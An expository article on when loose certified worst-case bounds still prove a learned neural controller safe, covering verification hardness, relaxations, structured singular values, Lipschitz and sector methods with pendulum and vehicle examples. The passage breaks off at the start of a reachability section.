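# When a loose worst-case bound is useful evidence that a learned controller is safe

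## What a worst-case bound says, and when it says nothing

A worst-case bound on a controller is a proven upper limit on the loss that any permitted run of the system can cause. Robust control, the branch of control engineering that deals with imperfectly known systems, has used such bounds since the 1980s, but applying them to learned controllers is newer. A learned controller is a control policy, usually a neural network, whose parameters come from training and which acts repeatedly on a physical or simulated system, called the plant. Simulation can show that the controller usually does well, but someone who has to argue that it is safe often needs a stronger claim that covers every starting position, gust of wind and modelling error within stated limits.

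Suppose a neural network steers a vehicle along the centreline of a corridor 10 m wide. The *loss* of a run measures how badly it went, and here it is the vehicle's greatest distance from the centreline. The *operating set* contains the starting states, disturbances and model errors for which the engineer claims a guarantee, say any start within 20 cm of the centreline and any side wind up to a given strength. The *true worst case*, L*, is the largest loss the controller can actually cause over that set:

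L* = max ℓ(w) over all w in the operating set,

where ℓ(w) is the loss of the run that starts and unfolds as w prescribes. For this vehicle let L* be 0.6 m. The engineer does not know that. What she has is a *certified bound* U, a computed number with a proof that it is at least as large as L*, and in her case it comes out at 1.5 m. She also has simulations, and in the worst of them the vehicle drifted 0.5 m. That run gives a lower bound, B, since nothing that happens inside the operating set can exceed the worst that can happen there. So

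B ≤ L* ≤ U, or 0.5 ≤ 0.6 ≤ 1.5.

The *overshoot* is the gap between U and L*, here 0.9 m, or a factor of 2.5. The *tolerance* T is the largest loss the safety argument allows. It depends on the physical surroundings, such as the distance from the centreline to the nearest pillar. A bound is *valid*, or *sound*, if it is at or above L*. It is valid only under the assumptions of its proof, such as a model of how the tyres grip.

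Research on image classifiers gives a reason for caution about relying on B and simply searching harder for bad runs. In that research, an "attack" is a search for a small change to an image that makes the classifier err. A successful attack raises B, but a failed one doesn't prove that other attacks would fail. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*, recount that one team's new attacks broke seven defences published at a single 2018 conference. *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (2018) argues for upper bounds because they avoid the inaccuracy of lower bounds without requiring an exact answer. In practice one wants both bounds. For one digit-reading network, Raghunathan and colleagues' attack caused errors on 9% of test images. Their certificate proved that no attack of the permitted size could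 cause errors on more than 18%, so the true worst-case error rate lies between those figures.

### Why the exact worst case is rarely available

Many of the networks in this literature consist of rectified linear units, or ReLUs, which pass a positive input through unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. If we fix which units are on and which are off, the network becomes a linear function, and finding its worst output is a linear program, which computers can solve quickly. But a network with n units can have as many as 2ⁿ on-off patterns, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for each of the 300-unit aircraft networks in *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017).

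The same paper argued that it is NP-complete to decide whether a given ReLU network maps any permitted input to a forbidden output. A problem is in NP if we can check a proposed solution quickly, and NP-complete if it is also as hard as any other problem in NP. No known algorithm solves every instance of an NP-complete problem in polynomial time, and most computer scientists expect that none exists.

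*Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2021) repairs gaps in the original proof by Katz and colleagues. Katz and colleagues had treated the offending input as the solution to check, but their argument did not rule out inputs whose real-number values need enormously many digits. Sälzer and Lange instead check the on-off pattern of the units, one bit per unit, and use a linear program for the rest. The other half of the proof encodes a logic puzzle as a network, which requires forcing each input to behave like a 0 or a 1. The original construction also allowed other values, so Sälzer and Lange replace it with one that computes |x − ½| − ½, which is zero only at x = 0 and x = 1. They then show that the problem stays hard for networks with one layer and one output.

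A violation can be proved briefly by giving the pattern that leads to it, but the absence of violations has in general no comparably short proof unless the complexity classes NP and coNP are equal, which most researchers believe they are not. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) proves this kind of hardness for networks with only two layers. *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (2017) shows that computing the worst-case loss itself, rather than just deciding whether a violation exists, is also NP-hard.

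One version of the problem is to find the smallest change to an input that makes the network fail, where the size of a change is the sum of the absolute changes to the coordinates. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) proves that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an estimate of that distance to within a factor of about ln n for a network of n neurons. For 10,000 neurons, ln n is about 9. The theorem is asymptotic and concerns a distance rather than a loss, so this figure does not predict the looseness of a bound for any particular controller. Still, better programming will not remove all the looseness from fast methods.

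All this concerns a single evaluation of the network (the open loop). A controller works in a *closed loop*, where controller and plant act on each other over time. In *Iterated Narrow Networks*, Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026) studied a ReLU network at most four units wide whose output becomes its next input, and asked whether any starting point in one region ever leads into another. If the limit on the number of steps is written in unary (one mark per step), the question is NP-complete. If the limit is written in binary, so that a few digits can stand for a very long run, the question is complete for NEXP, the exponential-time counterpart of NP. With no limit it is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm answers it correctly for every such network. The proof relies on networks built to imitate arbitrary computer programs, which a trained controller is unlikely to resemble. Such hardness results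 describe the worst instance, and Katz and colleagues still proved several properties of their 300-unit networks exactly, because the search could ignore many of the units.

### How verifiers overestimate

Most verifiers compute bounds that are valid but not exact. They *over-approximate* by replacing the network, or the whole closed loop, with a simpler set that contains all of its real behaviours and usually some others. The largest loss in that set is a valid U. *Neural Network Verification in Control* (Everett, 2021) describes the choice of method as a trade-off between computation time and conservatism, with the approximations getting worse as the input set grows. In a closed loop, the excess from one step also carries into the next.

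If the input to a ReLU can lie anywhere between a negative number a and a positive number b, the verifier approximates the ReLU's graph by the region between two straight lines, one below and one above. The upper line runs from (a, 0) to (b, b). At an input of zero, the ReLU outputs 0, but the upper line is at −ab/(b − a), which is 1 when the range is −2 to 2.

An example from Raghunathan and colleagues, with numbers filled in, shows how a bound can be loose. Two inputs x₁ and x₂ each lie between −1 and 1. One unit computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and another computes ReLU(x₁ − x₂). The largest possible sum of their outputs is 2. Interval arithmetic, the crudest method, gives a bound of 4 because it bounds each unit separately. Each unit can reach 2, but no single input brings both to 2. The straight-line relaxation gives 3. *Splitting* the operating set tightens the interval bound. Cutting the range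 of x₂ into pieces of width w and applying interval arithmetic to each gives an overall bound of 2 + w, which is 4 without splitting, 3 with two pieces and 2.5 with four. With many inputs to split, the number of pieces multiplies.

The overshoot can also grow with the size of the network. For networks with random weights, d inputs and d hidden units, Raghunathan and colleagues proved that the straight-line bound grows at least like d², while the bound from their semidefinite relaxation, which treats the units jointly, grows no faster than d^1.5. The true value lies below both, so the straight-line bound for these networks overshoots by a factor that grows at least like the square root of d.

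An estimate can be close to the true worst case without being a valid bound, however. *Certified Training* (2022) compares several estimates of worst-case loss with the exact value, which a slow integer program computes. A sound method always gives a value at or above the exact one, and an attack gives a value at or below it. The paper's own estimate, which applies interval arithmetic to a smaller box of inputs, is closer on average than either. It is a good training signal, but it can't serve as a certificate because it often falls below the true worst case. For the vehicle, an estimate of 0.58 m would be much closer to 0.6 m than the bound of 1.5 m, but if someone relied on it to place a pillar at 0.59 m, the vehicle would eventually hit the pillar.

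### Four verdicts

Is a bound 2.5 times too large too loose? That depends on the pillars. If they stand 2 m from the centreline, the bound of 1.5 m settles the matter, and an exact figure of 0.6 m would not change the answer. If they stand 1 m away, the same bound with the same overshoot settles nothing. The overshoot has to fit into the headroom between the true worst case and the tolerance:

U ≤ T exactly when U − L* ≤ T − L*.

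The headroom is 1.4 m in the wide arrangement and 0.4 m in the narrow one. The overshoot is 0.9 m in both, so the bound proves safety only in the wide arrangement. A controller with L* = 1 cm can have a bound of 1 m, a hundred times L*, and the bound still proves it safe for T = 2 m. Another controller with L* = 0.95 m has a bound of 1.05 m, only about a tenth above L*, but this bound can't prove it safe for T = 1 m. When L* exceeds T, the headroom is negative and no valid bound can prove the controller safe, however tight it is.

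| Verdict | Condition | The vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Proved safe | U ≤ T, over the whole operating set | U = 1.5 m, T = 2 m |
| Shown unsafe | B > T | B = 0.5 m, T = 0.4 m |
| Inconclusive | B ≤ T < U | B = 0.5 m, U = 1.5 m, T = 1 m |
| Vacuous | The certificate excludes nothing not already known, or covers almost no states | U = 50 m between walls 10 m apart |

Showing that a controller is unsafe requires a *counterexample*, a concrete run that violates the requirement. A high U is not enough, because the run that attains U may exist only in the over-approximation. Since L* is 0.6 m, the vehicle is safe with T = 1 m and unsafe with T = 0.55 m, but in both cases the engineer sees a worst observed run below the tolerance and a bound above it.

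An inconclusive result can still hint that an input is vulnerable. Raghunathan and colleagues measured how close their attack came to changing the answer on images their certificate failed to cover. The average remaining margin was 1.2 on those images and 4.5 on the certified ones. They suspected that stronger attacks would break some of the uncertified images. The failure to certify was informative here because the bound was fairly tight.

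*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that returns "verified", "falsified" or "unknown". The tool first searches for a counterexample, then makes one quick pass to compute bounds. If neither step decides the question, it repeatedly splits the operating set, bounding each piece and continuing to look for violations. It returns "unknown" if the time limit runs out, so that result may reflect the time limit as much as the controller. The tool cannot label a bound "vacuous" because its input doesn't include what the engineer already knew.

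### Two routes to a vacuous certificate

The corridor walls already keep the vehicle within 5 m of the centreline. A certified bound of 50 m is valid but rules out nothing more. Even where the bound of 1.5 m is inconclusive, it rules out every deviation between 1.5 m and 5 m, which is useful for deciding where to place the next pillar. A bound is vacuous in this sense when it is no smaller than a limit that was already known.

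Raghunathan and colleagues call a certificate vacuous when it leaves a possible error above 90%, roughly what blind guessing among ten digits would produce. For one of their networks, the straight-line method could not rule out an error of 97%, while the semidefinite method lowered that bound to 20%. Vacuity is therefore a property of the certificate, and a vacuous result should not count against the controller.

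A bound can also be uninformative because its scope is too small. Suppose a certificate proves that the vehicle never strays more than 3 cm, provided that it starts within 1 mm of the centreline, points straight ahead and meets no wind. The bound is tight, but almost no real run satisfies the conditions. A certificate that covers only a single start and no disturbances amounts to one simulation. Stability certificates can have the same problem when the guaranteed region of attraction (the starting states from which the system is sure to settle at its target) is a tiny fraction of the states the system actually visits. There is no sharp threshold for "almost no states", and it is tempting to shrink the set because over-approximations tighten as their input sets shrink, so a bound means little unless the operating set is stated next to it.

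In model checking, the automatic verification of hardware and software designs against logical requirements, "vacuity" has an older, different meaning. Gurfinkel and Chechik (2010), in *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic*, give the example of a requirement that every request is eventually acknowledged. A system in which no request ever occurs satisfies this requirement, but that is no evidence that the system would acknowledge one. They cite researchers at IBM who found that about 20% of specifications typically passed vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design, and that these passes always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the environment. Commercial model checkers now check for vacuity as a standard step, according to *Bounded Loops* (2026).

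In the corridor example, the equivalent would be a rule that the vehicle must brake within half a second whenever it comes within 1 m of a wall. With L* = 0.6 m, the vehicle never comes closer than 4.4 m, so the rule's condition is never met and the rule holds exactly over the whole operating set. Making the result informative about the brakes would take a different requirement or a different model, not a tighter bound or a wider scope. Control engineers have also borrowed the check. *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2016) applies it to a requirement that a speed exceed 100 within ten time units, or exceed 80 within a further ten. The condition on 100 is redundant, since any speed above 100 is also above 80. Below, "vacuous" refers to a bound that is too large or a scope that is too small.

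### Comparing two controllers by their bounds

Suppose the engineer has two candidate networks, X and Y, for the same vehicle and the same operating set.

| | Worst run found (B) | True worst case (L*) | Certified bound (U) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller X | 0.5 m | 0.6 m | 1.5 m |
| Controller Y | 0.85 m | 0.9 m | 1.1 m |

Y has the smaller upper bound, but its true worst case is 30 cm worse than X's. The bounds mislead because the verifier overestimates the worst case by 0.9 m for X and 0.2 m for Y, and the overestimate can differ from one network to another. To prove that X has the lower worst case, the engineer needs X's upper bound to fall below Y's lower bound. X's upper bound is currently 1.5 m, which is above Y's lower bound of 0.85 m. Splitting would complete the proof if it brought X's upper bound down to 0.8 m.

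She may still have good reason to deploy Y. If the tolerance is 1.2 m, only Y has been proved to stay within it, and a safety argument can't rely on unproved claims. But it would be a mistake to report afterwards that Y drifts less.

The results of Raghunathan and colleagues include a real case, with classifiers instead of controllers. They compared a network trained to have a low straight-line bound with one trained against attacks, without any bound. The straight-line method showed that the worst-case error was at most 22% for the bound-trained network, but gave only a vacuous limit of 100% for the attack-trained one. The semidefinite method, however, proved that the attack-trained network errs on at most 18% of the images, while an actual attack fooled the bound-trained network on 18%. Up to rounding, the attack-trained network was therefore at least as robust, despite its vacuous straight-line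 bound. The straight-line method is tight when few units switch between on and off as the input varies. Training against that bound produces networks with this property, but the attack-trained network's training did nothing to encourage it.

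## Gain bounds in robust control, from uncertain plants to a neural network on a pendulum

The usual method in robust control is to split the system into a part M that the engineer can model and a block Δ that she can't, connected in a loop so that each one's output is the other's input. Δ might stand for unknown friction, a delay in a motor or an error in the model. She then replaces Δ with the set of all blocks that obey some simple bound, and tries to prove that the loop is stable with every one of them. The set over-approximates Δ, so a proof covers the real Δ, but the proof may fail because of a block that could never occur in her plant.

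### The small-gain condition

The simplest bound of this kind is on the *gain*, the largest factor by which a block can enlarge a signal. Suppose that M has gain g and Δ has gain at most r. A disturbance that enters the loop comes back after one trip at no more than gr times its original size, after two trips at no more than (gr)² times, and so on. If gr is below 1, these echoes add up to a finite total and the loop is stable. This is the small-gain condition:

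gain of M × gain of Δ < 1.

At a single frequency, M acts on signals as a matrix. Its gain is its largest singular value σ̄(M), the greatest factor by which it can lengthen a vector. Ball, Groenewald and ter Horst (2014) state the theorem this way in *Bounded Real Lemma and Structured Singular Value versus Diagonal Scaling*: if σ̄(M) < 1, then I − ΔM is invertible for every matrix Δ of gain at most 1. If I − ΔM were not invertible, some nonzero signal u would satisfy u = ΔMu and could circulate in the loop forever without any input.

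The condition uses only two numbers, so it is easy to check. This also means it can be very loose, since the signals that M amplifies most may be ones that the real Δ never produces.

### Two perturbations and a change of units

Take a system with two inputs and two outputs,

M = [[0, 10], [0.01, 0]],

where each inner bracket is a row. M multiplies its second input by 10 to produce its first output, and its first input by 0.01 to produce its second output. Two independent perturbations close the loop: δ₁ turns the first output into the first input, and δ₂ turns the second output into the second input. The largest singular value of M is 10, so the small-gain condition proves stability as long as both perturbations stay below 0.1.

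However, a signal that goes all the way round the loop passes through both entries of M, so it is multiplied by 10, δ₁, 0.01 and δ₂, which gives 0.1 × δ₁δ₂. The signal can sustain itself only if this product equals 1, which requires δ₁δ₂ = 10. The smallest such perturbations both have size √10, about 3.16. The loop therefore tolerates perturbations more than 30 times as large as the small-gain condition allowed.

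The *structured singular value*, μ, takes account of this. John Doyle and Michael Safonov introduced it independently in the early 1980s. It is defined as

μ(M) = 1 / (size of the smallest permitted Δ for which I − MΔ is singular),

where "permitted" means that Δ has the right structure, here two separate perturbations with no connection between them. In the example μ is 1/3.16, or about 0.316. If the engineer permits every possible Δ, μ rises to σ̄(M), which is 10. The Δ responsible has size 0.1 and feeds a tenth of the first output into the second input. She knows that her plant has no such connection. The figure of 10 is thus the exact answer for a larger set of perturbations than hers.

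To get closer to μ without computing it, control engineers use the scaled upper bound

μ(M) ≤ min over D of σ̄(DMD⁻¹),

where D ranges over the invertible matrices that commute with every permitted Δ (that is, DΔ = ΔD). In the example it is enough to let D multiply the first channel by a number d, which amounts to measuring that channel in different units. This leaves δ₁ unchanged, because its input and its output change units together. The scaled matrix is [[0, 10d], [0.01/d, 0]], and its largest singular value is the larger of 10d and 0.01/d. The best choice makes the two equal, at d ≈ 0.032, where both come to 0.316. Scaling has recovered μ exactly. Every choice of D gives a valid bound, so an optimiser that stops early costs the engineer some tightness but no soundness.

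How much the scaling matters depends on how large the perturbations can be. If they can reach size r, the bound proves stability when r times the bound is below 1:

| Largest perturbation r | r × 10 (unscaled) | r × 0.316 (scaled) | The truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.5: proves stability | 0.016: proves stability | Always stable |
| 1 | 10: inconclusive | 0.316: proves stability | Always stable |
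| 4 | 40: inconclusive | 1.26: inconclusive | Some perturbations destabilise the loop |

Here μ is the true worst case, 10 and 0.316 are two certified bounds on it, and the tolerance is 1/r. An engineer who knows that her perturbations stay below 0.1 can use the bound of 10 without tightening it, even though it is about 32 times too large.

For a system that changes over time, M is a different matrix at each frequency, and μ has to stay below 1 at all of them. In practice, engineers evaluate the scaled upper bound on a grid of frequencies, as Adams, Dahdah and Forbes (2025) explain in *dkpy*, which presents their open-source software for such analyses. The test would miss a narrow peak between two grid points, so it strictly certifies only the frequencies on the grid.

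### How far the scaled bound can lie above μ

Computing μ exactly is NP-hard in general. Let f be the number of full blocks in Δ (matrices with arbitrary entries) and s the number of repeated scalars (single unknown numbers that appear in several places). According to a summary by Ball and colleagues, the scaled bound equals μ for every matrix M only if 2s + f is at most 3. The worked example meets this condition because it has two full blocks of size one. When 2s + f is greater than 3, there is no general limit on the gap between μ and the scaled bound, even if the numbers of blocks are fixed.

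The bound can also be exact because of the entries of M. Colombino and Smith (2015), in *A Convex Characterization of Robust Stability*, proved that for the most common structures of Δ, the scaled bound equals μ whenever M has no negative entries. This is a second reason the bound is exact in the worked example. The result also applies to systems whose signals are never negative, such as the power control of wireless transmitters. These systems have their largest gain at frequency zero, so a single test there replaces the sweep over frequencies.

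Even where the scaled bound exceeds μ, it is the true value if the perturbations may vary with time. Ball and colleagues describe this result from the 1990s and extend it to more general structures. Whether the bound is an overestimate therefore depends on what the engineer is unsure about. For a payload whose mass is unknown but fixed, the gap between the bound and μ is a real overestimate. Friction that drifts as a joint warms up is an intermediate case, because the bound also covers perturbations that change very fast.

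The engineer can't tell which situation she is in from an upper bound alone, but a lower bound can help her find out. Any permitted Δ that makes I − MΔ singular proves that μ is at least 1 divided by the size of Δ. In the example, setting both perturbations to 3.16 proves that μ is at least 0.316. This matches the scaled upper bound, which settles the value of μ. If she had only the unscaled bound of 10 to compare it with, a gap of a factor of 32 would remain unexplained. The perturbation is also a concrete counterexample, so she can consider whether it could occur in her plant.

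*Structured Singular Value of a Repeated Complex Full-Block Uncertainty* (Mushtaq, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2022) computes both kinds of bound for a fluid between two plates, one of them moving. Δ stands for the nonlinear part of the flow, and a large μ suggests a tendency to turn turbulent. The calculations cover 4,500 pairs of wavenumbers, which describe how a disturbance varies along and across the flow. The same unknown block appears three times in the model. Earlier studies treated the three copies as independent because the standard software could not handle the repetition, so the team did the calculation once with independent copies and once with identical ones.

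| | Copies treated as independent | Copies treated as identical |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs with bounds within 5% of each other | 99.8% | 98.9% |
| Average gap | 0.46% | 3.8% |
| Largest gap | 7.09% | 9.33% |
| Computing time for the upper bounds | about 2 minutes | about 4 hours |

The gap was therefore small almost everywhere in this application, although it has no limit in theory. The 3.8% is partly the result of a choice, because the program stopped improving an upper bound once it was within 5% of the lower bound. Mushtaq and colleagues list the possible causes of a large remaining gap: the scaled bound may really lie above μ, the search for the best D may have stalled, or the search for a destabilising Δ may have stalled. The engineer can test for a stalled search by running it longer or from another starting point.

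Treating the three copies as independent gave smaller gaps between the upper and lower bounds, but the copies should be identical. It also gave higher upper bounds overall, and a prominent peak that disappears once the copies are identical. Bounds that agree to within half a percent show that the calculation is tight for the modelled set of perturbations, but not that the set is the right one. The lower bound isn't guaranteed to hold for identical copies either, because the destabilising Δ behind it may need the three copies to differ.

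### A neural network as the difficult block

An engineer who deploys a neural network knows every weight in it, but the network is still hard to analyse. She can treat it as she would an uncertain quantity such as friction, by replacing it with the set of all functions that share one of its simple properties. A common choice is the *Lipschitz constant*, the largest ratio between a change in the network's output and the change in its input that caused it. Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*, point out that this constant bounds the gain of a neural network controller. By the small-gain condition, a stable plant with a gain of 0.5 then forms a stable loop with any controller whose Lipschitz constant is below 2.

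The oldest bound on the constant is the product of the layers' gains. Each layer applies a weight matrix and then an activation function such as the ReLU or the tanh, whose slope is never more than 1. The network therefore can't amplify a change by more than the product of the largest singular values of its weight matrices. Suppose the first layer of a two-channel network multiplies the inputs by 10 and 0.1, a ReLU acts on each channel, and the second layer multiplies the results by 0.1 and 10. The product of the norms is 10 × 10 = 100, but each channel has an overall gain of 1, and so does the network. The product overestimates the gain much as the unscaled bound did for M, by combining two amplifications that no signal undergoes together.

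LipSDP, the method of Fazlyab and colleagues, is a semidefinite program, a type of optimisation over matrices solvable in polynomial time. If the input of an activation changes by a, its output changes by some b between 0 and a, so b(a − b) ≥ 0. LipSDP multiplies each of these inequalities by a nonnegative number and adds them up. It searches for the multipliers that prove the smallest ρ such that the squared change in the network's output is at most ρ times the squared change in its input. The square root of ρ is a valid bound on the Lipschitz constant.

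The LipSDP-Layer variant uses one multiplier per layer, and LipSDP-Neuron uses one per neuron. For the two-channel network, LipSDP-Layer gives a bound of about 50 and LipSDP-Neuron gives exactly 1. With the plant of gain 0.5, the LipSDP-Neuron bound proves stability, while the LipSDP-Layer bound and the crude product of 100 are inconclusive. With a plant of gain 0.005, the crude product would have been enough to prove stability.

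The paper presents a third variant, LipSDP-Network, as the most accurate, but the constraints it adds on pairs of neurons are invalid. They wrongly imply that two neurons' output changes can't differ by more than their input changes do. Suppose one ReLU's input rises from −1 to 0, so its output stays at 0, while another's input rises from 0 to 0.9, so its output also rises by 0.9. The input changes differ by 0.1, but the output changes differ by 0.9. A bound computed with LipSDP-Network is therefore not a certificate. LipSDP-Layer and LipSDP-Neuron are unaffected because they don't use pairs.

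LipSDP-Neuron can still overestimate a network's Lipschitz constant. The network ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) returns x, so its constant is 1. But the inequality for each unit also permits a unit that passes every input through unchanged, and with two such units the network would return 2x. No method that relies on these inequalities alone can prove a bound below 2. In the paper's main experiment, on digit-reading networks with five hidden layers, Fazlyab and colleagues judged their bounds to be almost equal to the true constants because the bounds were close to the norm of the product of all the weight matrices. For ReLU networks, that norm is not a reliable lower bound on the true constant. In the two-unit example, the norm is 2 and the true constant is 1. The experiment does show that LipSDP-Neuron gave tighter bounds than the two rival methods they tested.

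More accurate bounds take longer to compute. On a network with one hidden layer of 3,000 units, LipSDP-Neuron took about 12 minutes and LipSDP-Layer about 8. Fazlyab and colleagues also handled a network of 50,000 units in about 12 minutes by cutting it into pieces of five layers and multiplying the bounds for the pieces, but each cut brings back some of the looseness of multiplying norms. *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks* (Xue, Lindemann and colleagues, 2022) shows how to break the large matrix constraint into smaller ones with no loss of accuracy. Even so, according to *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025), methods based on LipSDP still scale much less well than multiplying norms.

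### Why a gain bound can't balance a pendulum

In *Stability Analysis using Quadratic Constraints for Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, Yin, Seiler and Arcak (2020) studied a neural network that balances a pendulum upright. The pendulum has a mass of 0.15 kg and a length of 0.5 m, and the motor can exert at most 0.7 newton-metres (Nm). The controller, trained by reinforcement learning, has two layers of 32 tanh units and takes the angle and angular velocity as inputs.

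For this plant, even the exact Lipschitz constant L would be useless by itself. The controllers with a constant of at most L include one that always outputs zero, so a proof that covered all of them would prove that an upright pendulum balances without control, which is false. The uncontrolled pendulum has infinite gain, so the small-gain condition allows the controller no gain. A common fix is to split the controller into a linear part that stabilises the plant and a remainder, and to bound only the remainder's gain.

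Yin and colleagues instead describe each activation by a *sector*. A function lies in the sector [α, β] if its graph stays between two lines through the origin with slopes α and β. The tanh lies in the sector [0, 1] for all inputs. They call this global sector "often too coarse", and it must fail on the pendulum because it allows every unit to output zero, so it includes the controller that does nothing. If the input stays between −v and v, the tanh lies in the narrower sector [tanh(v)/v, 1]. For v = 0.1 this is about [0.997, 1], so the tanh is nearly linear over that range.

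A controller with a single unit shows the effect on the same pendulum. Suppose it commands a restoring torque of tanh(θ) Nm at an angle of θ radians from upright. Gravity pulls the pendulum away from upright with a torque of 0.736 sin θ Nm, which is never more than 0.736θ. For angles up to 0.95 radians, or 54°, the motor's torque, limited to 0.7 Nm, is at least 0.736θ. That is enough to overcome gravity, and friction then ensures that a pendulum released at rest settles upright. The controller actually recovers from any angle up to 72°, where gravity's torque reaches 0.7 Nm. Beyond that the motor is too weak, and a pendulum at rest falls whatever the controller does.

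The straight-line bounds therefore make the proven recovery range 18° smaller than the true one. This gap is harmless if the pendulum only has to recover from pushes of 30°. For pushes of 60°, the proof is inconclusive even though the pendulum does recover, and for pushes of 80°, the claim that it recovers is false.

### What the sector analysis certifies

For the full network, Yin and colleagues first assume a limit on the inputs to the first layer, which they set at 0.1. They use interval arithmetic to carry this limit through the network and find a sector for each unit. They also bound the nonlinearity in gravity with a sector. Within 0.73 radians of upright, the difference between θ and sin θ lies between 0 and 0.087θ, so they can treat the plant as linear plus a small uncertain block. Another sector covers the motor's torque limit.

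A semidefinite program then looks for a matrix P that makes V = xᵀPx shrink at every time step, for every combination of blocks that lie in their sectors. Here x holds the angle and the angular velocity. Such a V is called a *Lyapunov function*, and it behaves like an energy that the system keeps losing until it comes to rest.

The sectors hold only near upright, and the proof that the pendulum stays near upright relies on the sectors. A second condition in the program avoids this circularity by requiring the ellipse V ≤ 1 to fit inside the region where the assumed input limit holds. The sectors are then valid for any state in the ellipse, so if the state starts there, V shrinks at every step and the state stays in the ellipse. The ellipse is therefore a certified part of the region of attraction.

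For the pendulum, the certified ellipse lies within 0.73 radians (42°) of upright. Yin and colleagues plot it with simulated trajectories but don't estimate what share of the true region it fills. Determining how this network behaves between the edge of the ellipse and the motor's limit of 72° would require simulation or a better certificate.

Raising the assumed input limit enlarges the region the ellipse must fit inside, but it also loosens the sectors, and eventually the program finds no P at all. Yin and colleagues suggest trying a range of limits and keeping the one that gives the largest ellipse.

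The paper tests a better description of the activations on a different plant, a car at 28 m/s whose steering network keeps it in its lane. One analysis used only local sectors. A second, of the same car and network, added constraints on the slope of each activation, which relate its values at successive time steps. Both allowed for a 10% error in the steering actuator. With the added constraints, the largest workable input limit rose from 0.67 to 1.4. At a fixed limit of 0.6, the determinant of P⁻¹ (restricted to the car's own state) rose from 3.2 × 10⁵ to 1.1 × 10⁶. The paper treats this determinant as proportional to the volume of the certified region, but the volume is proportional to the determinant's square root, so the region grew by a factor of about 1.9. The second analysis required a larger semidefinite program, with one extra state for each of the 64 activations.

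### Keeping more of the plant and the network

Sector bounds on the plant can make a stability guarantee as conservative as sector bounds on the network do. Newton and Papachristodoulou (2022), in *Stability of Non-linear Neural Feedback Loops using Sum of Squares*, tested this on a Duffing oscillator, a spring that stiffens as it stretches, controlled by a ReLU network with two layers of two units each. When they replaced the cubic spring force with a sector bound, they could verify stability only for starting states within a circle of radius 0.2. They then kept the cubic term and searched for a Lyapunov function of degree four, proving expressions nonnegative by writing them as sums of squared polynomials. This showed that the oscillator settles from every starting state.

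Whether the certified circle would have been useful depends on how far from rest the oscillator normally starts. The oscillator is also an easier plant than the pendulum because it is stable without a controller.

An ellipse can be too rigid a shape for pendulums. *Neural Contraction Metrics with Formal Guarantees for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2025) concerns a stronger property, contraction, which means that any two runs draw closer together as measured by some metric. The test case was a pendulum whose neural controller was trained together with a Lyapunov function. A constant quadratic metric, which measures distance the same way everywhere, certified no reasonable region. With the same controller and plant, a metric represented by a second neural network certified about 90% of the known region of attraction.

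Sum-of-squares certificates have also been applied to controllers that run on hardware. Detailleur, Wahby and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesis and SOS-based Stability Verification of a Neural-Network-Based Controller*, trained a network to imitate a slower optimising controller for a two-wheeled inverted pendulum. They certified a region of attraction that they considered large enough to be relevant, then ran the network on the physical machine. The network kept the machine upright and performed better than a standard linear controller. The experiments give separate evidence that the model used to compute the certificate is adequate.

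Such a model also makes assumptions about timing. *Aperiodic-sampled neural network controllers with closed-loop stability verifications (extended version)* (2025) extends the quadratic-constraint analysis to a pendulum whose controller updates its command at irregular intervals. In the simulations, stability deteriorated as the intervals grew. A region certified for one update every 20 milliseconds may not be safe if the interval is sometimes longer.

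A global certificate for an unstable plant is possible if part of the controller can stabilise it without the activations. *Implicit Neural Networks as Static Controllers* (2026) gives conditions under which a loop settles exponentially fast from every starting state. An implicit network computes its activations as the solution of an equation instead of layer by layer. The paper's controller also has a direct linear path from measurement to command. This path still acts when all the activations output zero, so the sector [0, 1] no longer rules out a proof. For the pendulum, the motor's limit would still rule out a global certificate.

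The remaining difficulty is that certificates describing every activation need matrices that grow with the number of neurons, while a small-gain test needs only one number for the whole network. Wang, Seiler and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems*, propose a method between these two. It summarises the earlier layers with fast Lipschitz estimates and keeps a detailed description of how the last layers interact with the plant, so the size of the matrix conditions depends only on the widths of the last two layers. The small-gain test is a special case of this method, and repeated rounds of optimisation can improve on it.

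The method bounds how far apart two runs of the loop can drift, relative to the difference between their disturbances. In numerical experiments on large networks, Wang and colleagues obtained the best such bounds so far. The analysis allows activations that stay constant whatever their input, so the plant, together with any linear controller already in the loop, must be stable without the network. An upright pendulum would first need a linear controller to stabilize it.

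## A double integrator: how overestimates build up step by step

A Lyapunov function like the pendulum's covers all future time with a single region. Some safety questions have a deadline instead, such as whether a vehicle reaches its parking bay within five seconds without touching a wall. For these, engineers often follow the possible states forward in time. The *reachable set* Rₜ contains every state the closed loop can be in at time t. If R₀ is the set of allowed starting states and f is one step of the loop, controller included, then

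Rₜ₊₁ = f(Rₜ).

The vehicle is safe if no Rₜ touches the wall, and it arrives if the last one lies inside the bay.

Computing these sets exactly is usually intractable, so *forward reachability* tools compute larger sets that contain them. (Backward reachability works back from the unsafe states to find the starting states that lead to them.) At each step, a typical tool bounds the commands the network could give for states in the current set. It then applies the plant's equations to these states and commands, encloses the result in a simple shape such as a box, and uses that shape as the next step's starting set. The excess can grow because each step also carries forward any states in the shape that the vehicle could never be in.

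### Lost dependence

Suppose a trolley is x metres from its target, and at each step the controller moves it halfway there:

x⁺ = x + u, with u = −0.5x,

where x⁺ is the next position. The trolley starts somewhere in [−1, 1]. Substituting the command gives x⁺ = 0.5x, so the true range halves at every step.

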